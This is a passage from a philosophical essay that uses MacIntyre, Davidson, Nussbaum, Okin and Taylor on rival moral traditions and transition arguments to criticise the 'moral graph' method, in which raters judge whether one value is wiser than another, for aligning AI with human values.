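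Nothing in Rt restricts it to Thomists or any other group. Herdt therefore argues, in the passages that Lott quotes, that MacIntyre has supplied a standard that doesn't depend on a tradition, which he said nobody could find. Either MacIntyre's account of defeat is correct and his claim that all standards depend on traditions is false, or the account fails and he has no answer to the relativist.

Herdt grants that Rt depends on traditions in some ways. Its concepts have a history, and she thinks one of the abilities it calls for, empathetic imagination, grew out of the liberal tradition that MacIntyre attacks. People also have to apply it from their own standpoint. But they can state it without mentioning any particular dispute, and it remains valid outside the tradition in which it arose.

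She also suggests that MacIntyre could reply that every tradition of enquiry presupposes Rt, simply by being a tradition of enquiry. A group that tracks its unsolved problems and changes its beliefs to solve them already accepts that a belief which solves them is better than one which doesn't. Members would then discover Rt within their own history, as would members of every other tradition.

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who tries to ground morality in the conditions of fair discussion, argues in *Justification and Application* (1993) that people can learn from a rival tradition only if they already share standards with it. The example of the elders shows why this is plausible. An elder has to compare her colleagues' explanation of the children's behaviour with the neighbours' and find the neighbours' better. If "explanation" and "better" had unrelated meanings in the two traditions,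 she might change sides, but it would be odd to say that she had learned anything.

MacIntyre can reply that the elder needs only her own standards, which the neighbours' explanation happens to satisfy. This works well for an elder who stays at home, but less well for one who has learned the neighbours' way of thinking as a second first language, because she now has two sets of standards and must decide which to trust when they conflict. It seems wiser for MacIntyre to admit that all traditions of enquiry share some standards for what counts as solving a problem. Lott thinks MacIntyre can adjust to criticism about internal consistency without giving up anything fundamental. This admission would change little in his view, because he had denied only that rival traditions share enough standards, not that they share any.

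Rt doesn't seem to be enough. It applies only when one tradition is in crisis and the other isn't, so it can't decide between two traditions that are both in good order or both in crisis. People can also disagree about whether a problem has been solved. *Staying Grounded* (Yoston 2019), an undergraduate thesis, describes an imaginary tradition whose standards repeatedly cause crises and also help its members resolve them. Suppose the children in the religious community rebel every ten years, and each time the elders respond with more duties and the rebellion dies down for a while. An outsider might suspect that the duties cause the rebellions, while the elders believe their method has an excellent record.

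The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks people share more than rules for solving problems. In *Recoiling from Reason*, her 1989 review of MacIntyre's book for The New York Review of Books, she argues that consistency belongs to no single tradition, and that MacIntyre himself relies on it. She adds that people everywhere face the same kinds of situation. For example, they all know that they will die, and they all have appetites that are sometimes hard to control. On her reading, Aristotle introduces each virtue by picking out one of these situations. Courage is whatever trait enables a person to act well in the face of death. People can agree on this before they agree on what acting well would be, so they know that they are arguing about the same thing.

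Some disputes between moral traditions have a clear answer. Nussbaum quotes Aristotle on a law in the city of Cyme, under which a man who prosecuted someone for murder was certain to win if he could find enough witnesses among his own relatives. Aristotle called the law extremely stupid. A citizen of Cyme who wanted to punish murderers and spare the innocent could have seen what was wrong with it by his own standards, without adopting Athenian ones.

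The homework case involves a common experience of the kind Nussbaum describes, but perhaps not a common norm. Parents everywhere have to deal with children who won't do what they should, so a parent in Lagos and one in Lyon can be sure they are discussing the same difficulty. But sharing that difficulty doesn't settle how much it is worth to have a son who can put up with boredom. Nussbaum admits that moving from common experiences to common norms is an immense challenge, though she sees no reason to think it impossible.

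People in different traditions do share standards, as Herdt, Habermas and Nussbaum argue, but MacIntyre is right that those standards often don't settle a disagreement. Raters from almost anywhere could probably agree that a chatbot advising on a quarrel between two sisters should want to know what the other sister would say. One-sided evidence is a fault here for the same reason as in Cyme, so their agreement would rest on something close to a neutral standard. When raters agree that curiosity is wiser than discipline, it is much harder to name a standard that would have required a dissenting parent to agree with them.

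### Ketches and yawls

If members of rival traditions couldn't understand each other at all, they would have nothing to argue about. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) attacked the idea that different peoples, or scientists before and after a revolution, organise their experience by different systems of concepts, so that what is true in one system may not be true in another. He was not writing about MacIntyre, but if he is right, it may seem that there can't be incommensurable moral traditions either.

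Davidson proposes a test: two groups have different conceptual schemes only if neither can translate what the other says. He first considers a complete failure of translation. If we can't translate any of the noises some creatures make, why should we believe that the noises are a language? One answer is that the creatures use them to organise the world. But organising something means arranging the things in it, as a person organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts. Creatures who organised the same world as ours would need words for many of the same things, and we could translate those words.

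Another answer is that the creatures' sentences fit the evidence of the senses. Davidson argues that a theory's fitting all possible evidence is just its being true. A completely foreign scheme would therefore be a set of sentences, most of them true, that we can't translate. He thinks we can't make sense of this, because we explain what makes a foreign sentence true by translating it. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

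Davidson then turns to partial failures. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a ketch sails by and a friend with good eyesight says, "Look at that handsome yawl," he probably uses the word "yawl" a little differently from us, rather than being mistaken about the mast. We decide this by assuming he is right about most of what he sees. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks we have no choice about it. Until we credit people with mostly true beliefs, we can't work out what their words mean, and so we can't find out where they disagree with us. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

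Much of Davidson's objection misses MacIntyre because the two use "incommensurable" differently. Davidson takes the word from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend and uses it to mean "not translatable". MacIntyre means only that the standards both sides share don't settle the disagreement. Two sisters who grew up in one house and speak the same English could disagree in this way about whether to put their mother in a nursing home.

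Davidson's argument bears on what MacIntyre says about language. MacIntyre answers that understanding doesn't depend on translation, since a person who learns a second language as fully as her first can understand things in it that she can't say in her first. Nussbaum's review in The New York Review of Books has an example that would support his answer. The ancient Greeks had no concept exactly matching the Christian concept of the will, and explained actions by various kinds of reasoning, perceiving and desiring. A scholar who reads Greek can follow these explanations without having an English word for each step.

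Davidson would point out that the scholar has just explained all this in English. He makes the same point about the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who said that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated" and then used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. But MacIntyre can reply that English speakers often have to stretch their language to do this, with borrowed words and long explanations. Languages can grow in this way, so their eventual success doesn't show that English already had everything Greek had.

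Davidson and MacIntyre nearly agree on this narrower question. Davidson allows that translation can fail locally, as long as it succeeds in general, and MacIntyre's argument requires only local failures. Davidson has a good argument against the view that whole cultures cannot understand one another, but MacIntyre doesn't hold that view.

Counting raters' votes on a value can mislead, because raters may use the same word for different things, as in Davidson's example of a friend who calls a ketch a "yawl". A man who votes against discipline may reject a value that other people hold, or he may think of discipline as obeying someone for fear of punishment. A woman who votes for it may mean keeping a promise to oneself. They might agree completely if they talked for five minutes. A values card reduces this risk because it replaces the word with a list of things to attend to. On this point, Davidson's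 argument supports Klingefjord and colleagues' view that much moral conflict is only apparent.

Davidson says his method of charitable interpretation is meant to make disagreement intelligible, not to eliminate it. But a chatbot that interviews people about their values and looks for the most agreeable reading of each answer could eliminate much of it. The believer who wanted a young woman to see her religious leader, and ended up with a card about wise mentors, may have been misinterpreted in this way.

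### People with several traditions

MacIntyre writes in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* that adopting the standpoint of a tradition "prohibits one from adopting any rival standpoint". That seems right about a person who accepts a whole creed, since nobody can consistently believe both that God became man and that he didn't. It is less obviously right about people who draw on several traditions, taking their view of death from the Stoics, their view of property from John Locke and their view of Sunday observance from their families.

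Jeffrey Stout, an American scholar of religion, argues in *Ethics after Babel* (1988) that nearly everybody is in this second position, including the great moral thinkers. He calls what they do bricolage, after the French word for a handyman's work with whatever materials are lying around. His best example is Aquinas, MacIntyre's own hero, who combined ideas from Aristotle, Augustine, the Stoics, and Jewish and Muslim writers. We think of the result as one tradition mainly because he combined them so well.

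Nussbaum similarly notes in her review that MacIntyre blames Hume for leaving his native Scottish traditions and moving to London. But Aristotle left Thrace for Athens, Augustine left North Africa for Rome, and Aquinas left southern Italy for Paris even though his family tried to kidnap him to stop him. MacIntyre also objects when the English interfere with Scottish traditions but approves when the Pope corrects the bishops of Ireland. It is hard to say which tradition those bishops belonged to, and so whether the Pope was interfering from outside it or keeping order within it.

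One reply is to define more exactly what makes a tradition the one it is. MacIntyre says its members share certain fundamental agreements. Trenery (2014), in *Alasdair MacIntyre, George Lindbeck and the Nature of Tradition*, interprets these agreements with the help of Lindbeck, an American theologian who held that a religious doctrine works rather like a rule of grammar and guides how believers go on speaking and acting as members of their religion. People can then borrow freely from other traditions as long as they keep to the rules of their own, just as English remained English after taking the word "bungalow" from India.

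This is a good answer for a church with a creed or a school of philosophy. It is less helpful for a rater who goes to church at Christmas, does yoga and reads an economics column, because she may not recognise any set of rules as hers. MacIntyre agrees that many modern people are like this, but thinks they have lost something. Stout thinks they are doing what Aquinas did, with varying degrees of skill. He also draws on Davidson to argue that they agree about far more than they notice. They notice their disagreements because they argue about them, whereas nobody surveys them on shared beliefs, such as that parents should feed their children.

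Stout is right about most raters, but his objection requires a change to the thesis and does not refute it. Even if "her tradition" doesn't refer to anything definite, the rater in Ohio still judges by standards that other people may not share.

A developer can't make a sample neutral by recruiting equal numbers of people from each tradition, because no list of traditions would classify everyone. Asking raters why they answered as they did, and then grouping them by their reasons, would work better. Two raters from the same church may accept the move to curiosity by different standards, one because the boy will learn more and the other because he will stop shouting at his mother.

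### Who set the standards

MacIntyre compares a well-ordered community to a hockey team. In the last seconds of a crucial game, a player sees that a team-mate is better placed to score. If she cares about the good of the team and has judged the situation correctly, she must pass, and she doesn't need to think about it. Nussbaum, writing in The New York Review of Books, suspects that MacIntyre wants this kind of certainty for life as a whole. She asks how a community comes to agree so thoroughly about what its members must do.

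Nussbaum replies that authorities enforce agreement within these traditions. The Scottish thinkers whom MacIntyre admires held that their first principles were self-evident. But the people who had to find them so were philosophy professors, and the universities appointed only those with orthodox religious beliefs. In MacIntyre's account of Aquinas, the Church likewise limits debate. Nussbaum objects that a view is no better justified because its supporters can "beat dissenters into line". The Wilson Quarterly's *The Antiliberal Philosopher* reports a complaint that left-wing reviews of MacIntyre's book "were fragrant with anti-Catholicism". Whether or not that complaint is fair, the Scottish professors were Protestants, and Nussbaum's argument would also apply to a Marxist party that controlled university posts.

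In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin asks whose traditions MacIntyre appeals to, and considers what a woman today would find if she looked to them for guidance about justice. Men wrote nearly all the texts, and Aristotle thought that women should not take part in politics. She could learn a great deal from them about how citizens should live, but very little about how a woman could be a citizen. Okin also wants to know who decided that women should do the domestic work while men took part in public life.

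Okin criticises Walzer too, because he bases justice on a society's shared understandings. Where men have power over women, the understandings that everyone seems to share may be the men's. Walzer replies in *Feminism and Me*, published in Dissent, that an understanding of education that excluded women could not be a shared one, because women presumably didn't share it. It belonged to the dominant group, and a critic could use what the excluded women thought to argue against it. The essay also describes a harder case, in which people had defined politics and the professions as men's work, and an internal critic had few shared meanings to appeal to.

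People excluded by a tradition sometimes find more in it that they can use than outsiders expect. *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh's reply to a later essay by Okin, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear the headscarf, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Parekh thinks they were drawing on their tradition both to change it and to preserve it. Similarly, a woman can remind her church that its own scripture says God made both sexes in his image.

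MacIntyre can use such examples. On his account, members of a tradition claim that their beliefs have survived objections. If half the members were not allowed to object, the beliefs have been tested much less than the other half suppose. Exclusion is therefore a fault by the tradition's own standards, and people inside it can say so. This is a good reply, but it implies that centuries of agreement count for little until we know who was free to disagree. MacIntyre's traditions would lose a good deal of their authority by that test.

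Okin and Nussbaum show that a tradition's official standards may not be those of the people who live in it, though they don't show that people can reason without standards learned from someone. This gives the moral graph an advantage that MacIntyre's comparison with apprenticeship hides. Suppose the elders of a community hold that an eldest daughter should leave school to look after the younger children. A developer who asks the elders what is wise will hear that this is her duty. If he asks everybody in private and counts the answers equally, the daughters may tell him something else.

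A developer may also not hear objections to a duty from the eldest daughters who have to carry it out. Some of them will have heard only praise for the duty and will vote for it sincerely. Others will vote against it and lose, because eldest daughters are a minority in any community and the graph keeps only the edges that most raters accept. To judge whether a standard has survived objection, a developer therefore needs to know who objected, and in particular whether the objectors had to live by it.

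### The thesis that survives

The remaining thesis is about particular disputes, and it no longer requires each rater to have a tradition of her own. People judge which of two values is wiser by standards they have learned, usually from several traditions and sometimes from those with power over them. They share some of these standards with almost everyone, and the shared standards settle some disputes. In the others, a verdict of "wiser" depends on further standards, which other people can understand without having a reason to accept them.

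Such a verdict may be true, and people with different standards may agree on it. But their votes alone can't show that a neutral standard supports it. The law of Cyme fails by standards its own citizens could accept, but nobody has yet shown that the father who wants his son to do dull homework fails by standards he could accept.

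## Comparing values by the transition between them

The two parents may not need a standard that both accept. People often know that they have learned something even when they can't name the test they used. If other people can recognise this learning too, they might rank two values by looking at the move from one to the other. Taylor gives the fullest defence of this idea in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, a 1989 working paper. The essay is also a chapter of his *Philosophical arguments* (1995), which Klingefjord and colleagues cite when they describe moral learning as a series of locally justified steps.

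### Starting from what the other person accepts

Taylor thinks that most beginners in a philosophy class will say that reason can't settle moral disagreements. They have seen people argue about abortion. One side finds it obvious that a foetus isn't a person, the other finds it obvious that it is a human life, and neither can persuade the other. If reason can't settle this dispute, it may also fail against someone who sees nothing wrong with killing innocent people, such as a Nazi.

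Taylor replies that the students have the wrong model of moral argument. They assume that showing a man he is wrong takes facts or principles that he can't help accepting and that are enough to refute him. This "apodeictic" model, as Taylor calls it, would fail against a man who clearly and wholeheartedly rejected the ban on murder. But Taylor doubts that the Nazis were like that, because they never attacked the ban directly. They claimed that their victims weren't really human, or had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. People who offer such excuses admit that killing needs an excuse, and a critic can show that the excuses are absurd.

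Taylor calls this way of arguing "ad hominem", in the sense that it starts from something the other person already accepts, not that it insults him. The critic tries to show that the other person, once he is clear about what he accepts, can't both keep accepting it and hold the view in dispute.

Taylor uses his idea of strong evaluation to answer the objection that what people accept proves nothing about what they should do. A smoker, for example, can't help wanting cigarettes but has no duty to smoke. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Taylor first used the term in 1976. A woman who stops wanting a strawberry ice cream has only lost an appetite, but if she stops caring whether she is cruel, we think something has gone wrong with her. An ad hominem argument appeals to goals like avoiding cruelty, which people regard as binding whether or not they happen to want them. Klingefjord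 and colleagues took their definition of a value from the same part of Taylor's work, so a values card should in principle record the kind of commitment that such an argument can start from.

### The demand for criteria

In Taylor's classes, a student soon asks for "criteria", meaning considerations that clear-headed supporters of both sides have to acknowledge and that are sufficient to show which side is right. This is almost exactly a neutral standard. The student then points out that nothing meets both conditions in any important moral dispute, and concludes that the choice is a matter of taste.

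Taylor gives several reasons why this demand seems natural. Modern science describes a universe without goals, so a person's deepest commitments can look like mere facts about her psychology. Philosophers since Descartes have taught people to check their beliefs by tracing them back to foundations. And reformers suspect that anyone who argues from accepted commitments will end up defending the status quo. John Stuart Mill complained that moral intuitions can't improve, whereas the conclusions people draw from the principle of utility can. Taylor observes that Mill himself argued ad hominem, and in Taylor's view badly, when he defended that principle by trying to show that people already live by it.

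A better reason to reject the demand for shared criteria is that it would also rule out rational choice between scientific theories across a revolution. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists before and after a revolution disagree even about what would count as a test of their theories. If rational choice requires shared criteria, then nobody had a good reason to prefer Galileo to Aristotle. Taylor finds that conclusion much harder to believe than the idea that the demand is a mistake, and he is surely right.

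He argues that scientists can do without criteria if they compare moves between positions rather than the positions themselves, an idea he takes from MacIntyre's essay on epistemological crises. On this view, Y is better than X if someone can tell a convincing story in which people gain understanding by moving from X to Y, and nobody can tell an equally convincing story about moving from Y to X. The second requirement is called the asymmetry condition, and an argument that meets it is called a transition argument.

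A transition argument claims much less than a proof does. A physicist who proves that gravity weakens with the square of the distance has also ruled out every other power. If she shows only that moving from X to Y is a gain, Y may still be false, and somebody may later find a better Z. Taylor adds that the argument need not imply anything for people who hold some other view. Even a sound arrow from discipline to curiosity may therefore be irrelevant to a mother who makes her son do his homework because she promised his teacher she would.

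### What the Aristotelians couldn't explain

Taylor's simplest transition argument uses problems that the losing side already knows it has. Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves unless something is moving it. This works well for a cart, which stops when the horse does, but a cannonball keeps going after it has left the cannon. Philosophers in Padua and elsewhere looked for whatever was pushing the ball and never found it. According to theories of inertia, a moving body carries on in a straight line (or in a circle, as Galileo thought) until something interferes, so its continued motion doesn't need a cause.

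Taylor thinks that counting the facts each theory explains leaves out an important part of Galileo's case, which is that his followers could also explain the other side's history. They could see why generations of clever people had failed to find the thing that pushes a cannonball, whereas the Aristotelians had no similar account of Galileo's side. Taylor admits that something like a criterion remains in this example, since both sides agreed that the cannonball was a problem.

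Premodern and modern scientists agreed less about what science is for. Before the seventeenth century, Taylor says, to understand nature was largely to find one's proper place in a meaningful order, so nobody could separate studying the world from asking how to live in it. Modern scientists look for the kind of understanding a garage mechanic has of an engine, which lets him get it to work. Most people today would defend modern science by pointing to its technology. But a Platonist might reply that he had never asked for technology, and that modern civilisation has failed spectacularly to live in harmony with the cosmos, a complaint green parties also make. Because each side wins by its own standard, Taylor thinks a debate held on Olympus before either had any results would have ended in a draw.

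The older thinkers knew about practical tinkerers, whom they called "empirics", and had a theory about them. It held that matter is an imperfect copy of the Forms, so people who experiment with it will pick up a few useful tricks but never find exact and universal laws. When the tinkerers' successors did find such laws, and built things with them, the older thinkers could not explain this success. They could not dismiss it as irrelevant either, because everybody, including Platonists, knows that a person who gets better at handling something has understood it in at least one sense. Taylor regards this link between practical ability and understanding as a constant of human life. The older scientists had given it a very small place, and by their own standards they now had to give it a larger one.

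This is a good argument, but it depends on a success that nobody can overlook, and values rarely produce anything as hard to deny as a steam engine. Levy, in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, allows that Taylor's appeal to the human condition may work for Taylor's own example, but denies that it generalises. The best hope of extending it to the homework dispute would be a result that the father himself has to take seriously. If children who follow their curiosity grew up to be strikingly reliable at dull work, he could hardly call that irrelevant to his concerns.

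### Does the case against torture depend on astronomy?

Taylor thinks that some changes in morality have the same structure, and his main example is punishment. Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* opens with the torture and execution of a parricide in the mid-eighteenth century. Few parents today would take their children to watch such an execution, at least not without some shame.

On Taylor's account, people in the past saw pain as a reason against torture, as we do, but they thought it mattered more that a punishment undo the crime and restore a balance. They saw human society as a small copy of a meaningful cosmos, so an especially horrible crime called for an especially horrible punishment to restore that balance. Once people stopped believing in that kind of cosmos, nothing was left to outweigh the pain, and it became rational to care above all about reducing suffering.

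Taylor accepts that his example depends on a change in cosmology. He writes that whether the move away from torture was a gain depends on whether that change was rational. This is one reason he needs to show that people had good grounds for preferring Galileo.

A judge who kept the old cosmology might still come to believe that public penance restores the balance as well as torture on the scaffold does. He would then give up torture, which would be progress by his own standards. But his new view would be rather fragile because it would still rest on the old cosmology. If a crime seemed too terrible for penance, he would have every reason to return to torture.

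A second judge might accept modern physics in full and still think that some murderers deserve to die in agony. Taylor's argument gives him no reason to change his mind, because it removes a belief about the cosmos that he never held. A third judge might favour gruesome executions because he expects them to deter other murderers. One could at least ask him to look at the evidence, but it would be evidence about murderers, not about the cosmos.

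The dates also suggest that cosmology wasn't decisive by itself, since the execution Foucault describes took place about a century after Galileo's death. This doesn't refute Taylor, who is concerned with what justifies the change, not what caused it. He also says that the decline of the old cosmology was only one of several considerations, including a growing respect for ordinary life, and grants that some of the other motives may have been sinister if Foucault is right. But a judge who learns from physics that kingdoms don't mirror the heavens still hasn't learned how much a murderer should suffer. Taylor has a good argument against people who tortured for the sake of cosmic balance, but he would need different arguments against people who tortured for other reasons.

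### When cultures are very far apart

Right after this example, Taylor concedes that constants of human life are harder to establish in morality than in science, and that in many cases they may not help. The differences between some cultures may be so great that no ad hominem argument works between them. He returns to this point near the end, with the example of Aztec human sacrifice. Cortés thought the Aztecs worshipped the devil. Taylor says we understand almost nothing about what sacrifice meant to them, and that only our commitment to pluralism keeps us from an equally crude verdict.

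Taylor still thinks we should try to argue before giving up, and he suggests starting from the feeling, which people everywhere seem to share, that human beings are especially important. He apologises for how vague this is. It is compatible even with the belief, which some people have held, that human beings are so special that they are the proper food for gods. But when people encounter the idea of respecting each person regardless of rank or role, Taylor thinks it immediately seems right to them. He points out that religions which taught something like this often spread without conquest, as Buddhism did in India and Islam in Indonesia. He admits that their appeal doesn't show that people had good reasons for adopting them.

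Once people can imagine such respect, they have to argue about the exceptions. Opponents of equality for women had to concede that women are human beings, but claim that the order of things gave them other duties or that they couldn't do what men do. Critics could answer the first excuse by attacking the cosmology behind it, and the second by letting women try.

Taylor's hardest case is a community in which men may have a duty to kill a kinswoman who has lost her honour. He attributes this view, "on one account", to certain Berber tribesmen. Reading Mill to them would be useless. But a man who notices that other peoples define honour differently, and who also has to obey God, may begin to wonder what true honour requires. Taylor calls this an "epistemic gain", because people who can't conceive of any other way to live are missing a fact about the human condition, which is that each culture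 is one among many. He also thinks that this step is one of the most painful a person can take, that they may lose something valuable by taking it, and that it may be almost impossible to argue anybody into it.

Klingefjord and colleagues also use the phrase "epistemic gain" for a move to a value that corrects an error or omission in an earlier one. They credit the phrase to *Sources of the Self*, which Taylor published in the same year. But the gain in the honour example is modest. The man learns about the alternatives, and he might then decide that his own people had it right. Similarly, a father who discovers that other families don't insist on dull homework may still decide to insist on it.

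### The elephant in the classroom

Taylor's boldest argument, unlike those about the cannonball and the steam engine, does not rely on something the losing side had to admit. Usually we decide that a move was a gain because the new position is better than the old one. Taylor thinks we can sometimes reason in the opposite direction. If we know that a move consisted of removing an error, we can conclude that the new position is better without comparing the two in any other way.

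His first example is a lecturer who walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He stops, rubs his eyes and looks again carefully. The elephant is still there, and he guesses that somebody is playing a practical joke. He trusts the second look more than the first because he knows how to look at things properly and has just done so. His trust doesn't come from the answer being more probable, since "Maybe there is an elephant and maybe there isn't" was far more probable.

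Taylor's other examples are closer to ethics. Joe can't tell whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has been confusedly assuming that nobody resents a person they love. When he sees that love and resentment can go together, he realises that he does love her. Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings and feels cheated all the time. He eventually recognises his half-conscious assumption that the eldest child is owed something extra. He would never have defended this principle, and once he sees it clearly, he rejects it. Knowing how he came to change makes him confident that he has grown up.

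Taylor anticipates the objection that these changes are private, and perhaps just feelings of confidence. He replies that other people can help bring them about. A friend might suggest to Joe that he is confusing two things, and a social worker might describe Pete's resentment to him in words he comes to accept. Taylor believes this is the most common kind of practical reasoning.

The idea of wisdom behind the moral graph is closest to this argument. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests that one value may improve on another by addressing an error or omission in it, and that one can judge this from the perspective of the person who holds the value. The narrator of the astronomy story is rather like Pete. He had thought that success required discipline, and now he understands what he was really after.

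### The story told backwards

The astronomy story runs from discipline to curiosity. To satisfy the asymmetry condition, it must be more convincing than any story that runs the other way. Here is one:

> I used to think curiosity was all I needed, so I read about the stars when I felt like it and stopped when the maths got dull. After three years I still couldn't work out when Jupiter would rise. Then a friend made me promise to do an hour of problems every evening, whatever my mood. By spring I could work it out, and that made me happier than all the books I had read for fun.

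Like the original narrator, this one wanted achievement and personal growth all along and has found a better way to get them. His story seems about as plausible as the original. If so, the original doesn't show that curiosity is wiser than discipline, even for people who want the same things as its narrator.

Both stories can be made plausible, which isn't surprising given how GPT-4 wrote the original. It first had to state what both values were really about, then what the move had clarified about discipline, and then how several items on the discipline card had changed. Klingefjord and colleagues designed these steps to make a move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A competent writer with the same instructions could write such a story for many pairs of values, in either order. A rater who reads only one story can judge whether it is plausible, but not whether it is more plausible than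 its reverse. So it matters a good deal whether the raters in the trial ever saw a reversed story.

Discipline helped my narrator only because he was already curious about the stars, as a defender of the original might point out. But the first narrator had also spent years sticking to routines before curiosity did him any good. Each man benefited from what he had lacked, which suggests that the wiser value is knowing when to rely on curiosity and when to rely on discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues would call that a balancing value, and they would need a third card for it.

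The defender might also say that most children achieve more when they follow their curiosity. That may be true, but the best evidence for it would be a study of children, and the story would add nothing to such a study.

The asymmetry condition is sometimes easier to meet. The father stopped punishing his daughter when he learned that she needed glasses. The reverse story, in which he first buys her glasses and then grows wise enough to punish her instead, is absurd because he would have to forget what was wrong with her eyes. As a rough test, the original change was probably a gain if the person in the reverse story has to forget a fact. This test doesn't settle the case of the two astronomers, because neither has to forget anything.

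Real people also report moral growth in opposite directions. Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed one participant who had once thought she was pregnant while at college. She said that she would have had an abortion then, because she was more concerned about herself, but that she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. Another woman might grow up opposed to abortion, change her mind when her best friend needs one, and say that she used to judge people without knowing anything about their lives. Each woman would describe correcting an error, selfishness in the first case and ignorance in the second, and both could be sincere.

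### Who decides what counts as an error

If people from every tradition could recognise when a move removes an error, raters' verdicts might be neutral even though nobody could state a neutral standard. People do seem able to recognise some errors this way. Anyone who can see knows that a careful look is better than a hasty one, and people in all of MacIntyre's rival traditions agree that a contradiction is a fault. But Taylor also counts confusion and the neglect of a relevant factor as errors, and people need standards to decide what is confused and what is relevant.

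Suppose Pete comes from a family where the eldest son takes over the farm, supports his parents in old age and pays for his sisters' weddings. His relatives believe he is owed something extra, and they can explain why. His uncle would tell him to stop screaming, but would also say he was right to feel slighted. If a social worker then talked Pete out of the feeling, the uncle would say Pete had been dimly aware of something true and had now lost sight of it. Pete might feel the same sense of clarity whichever of them he listened to.

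In Taylor's version, the social worker is right because Pete would never have accepted the principle that the eldest deserves more. But Pete presumably learned to reject such principles from the people around him. So when he corrects his error, he still relies on standards he got from somewhere, even though he never has to mention them.

Taylor seems to accept this. In his conclusion, he counts the removal of an error as another ad hominem argument, because it too brings out something the other person can't repudiate. If so, his concession about distant cultures must also apply here. A person from a very different culture may be able to repudiate it easily.

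Levy goes further and claims that all the evidence from transitions is compatible with a thoroughgoing relativism. This is reasonable for Pete, since a relativist can say that he improved by one family's standards and got worse by another's. It is much less convincing for the girl who needed glasses, because the relativist would have to describe a tradition whose members could sensibly keep punishing her while knowing what we know about her eyes.

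A feeling of moral clarity is also harder to check. The lecturer trusts his second look partly because looking again has often worked before, and if he is still in doubt, he can walk up to the elephant and touch it. A man who has just joined a cult may feel that everything has finally become clear, but he has no similar way to test that feeling. His old friends will say he is more confused than ever, but the cult has taught him to expect that from them.

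Raters are in a weaker position than the social worker, who has to put her interpretation to Pete and give him the chance to reject it. They can't check the interpretation in the astronomy story with the man it describes, because he is a character GPT-4 generated to agree with it. The discipline card gives the story some support by mentioning a sense of achievement. But the claim that discipline had been about achievement came from GPT-4, not from the people who value discipline.

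Taylor's account suggests a better way to test the move. Developers could show the story to people who value discipline for their own reasons and ask whether it describes a confusion they have. If most said it did, and few people who value curiosity said the same about the reverse story, the developers would have a real transition argument. Its conclusion would apply to the people who recognised themselves in the story.

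## Historical cases of one tradition defeating or absorbing another

If people can recognise a gain in wisdom across moral traditions, there should be historical examples of it. MacIntyre looked for examples in the history of Western ethics. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he concludes that people who reason in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas have "every reason at least so far" to think that encounters with rivals have confirmed it.

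A good survey of raters might have picked up the gain if people on both sides saw it at the time. If only later generations saw it, they may just have learned to admire the winners, as schoolchildren tend to learn that their own country was on the right side of most of its wars.

### Aquinas between Augustine and Aristotle

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, translators put nearly all of Aristotle's surviving works into Latin. Christian teachers, who mostly followed Augustine, had to decide what to do with them. Aristotle explained in detail many things Augustine had said little about, such as how animals move and what a science is. But he also taught that the world had no beginning, which contradicted Genesis. Some churchmen tried to ban his works. Some philosophers, at least according to their enemies, taught his views but set them aside when they practiced their religion.

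Aristotle's followers had a problem too, which was to explain why people knowingly do wrong. Aristotle held that people aim at what seems good to them, and he blamed most wrongdoing on appetite, ignorance or a bad upbringing. Augustine remembered stealing pears as a boy, although he had better ones at home, and throwing most of them to the pigs. He concluded that the human will has a flaw that no upbringing can cure.

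Aquinas had studied both the Aristotelian and Augustinian traditions, which helped him see where each was weak. He argued that reason can't settle whether the world had a beginning. Aristotle's arguments for an eternal world were not proofs, so a Christian could believe Genesis and keep most of Aristotle's physics. His account of the will combined Aristotle's view that even a thief is after something that seems good to him with Augustine's view that people can turn away from what they know to be better and need God's grace to recover.

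An Aristotelian could have judged the argument about the world's beginning by his own standards. Aristotle had explained what a proof requires, so his students could check whether his arguments for an eternal world met those requirements. This is about as strong an example of persuasion across traditions as we could expect, but it concerns the age of the universe, not how to live. The argument about the will is closer to ethics but much less convincing to an outsider, because an Aristotelian might admit that Augustine's theft of the pears is hard to explain and still have no reason to believe in grace.

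Aquinas therefore seems to have absorbed Aristotle rather than defeated him. Quinn describes the result as Aristotelian elements in an Augustinian framework, and notes that it made the Pope superior to kings, as the soul is superior to the body. An ancient Athenian would hardly have recognised this as an answer to his own questions, and MacIntyre doesn't claim otherwise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre's book justifies Thomism "for Thomists, by Thomist standards". He takes each of Aquinas's conclusions to be only the best answer anyone had reached so far.

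Many of Aquinas's fellow Christians didn't think he had succeeded either. In 1277, three years after he died, Church authorities in Paris and Oxford condemned a number of Aristotelian teachings, including some of his. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, follows MacIntyre's later account of what happened next. The condemnations made it dangerous to teach Aquinas, and the leading theologians of the following generations were two Franciscans, John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham. Scotus held that the will determines itself, and he denied that human nature directs people to any end beyond this life. Thomists regard these changes as a decline, but Lutz acknowledges that the people who made them considered them improvements.

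In 1879 Pope Leo XIII told Catholic scholars to return to Aquinas. Lutz writes that for many decades before then, few people had studied Aquinas's works directly and at length, and that professors brought up on quite different ideas had to teach him from textbooks, which many students never got beyond. This account probably exaggerates the neglect, since the Church had declared Aquinas a saint in 1323 and the Dominicans, his own order, went on teaching him. But it is MacIntyre's account, and it implies that most of the experts best placed to see the gain in Aquinas's work missed it.

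If polled in 1277, the theologians of Paris would probably have said that Aquinas was not wiser than the Augustinians before him. Catholic philosophers in 1900 would probably have said that he was, at least in public. Neither poll would be strong evidence of whether he was wiser.

### Hume and the Scots

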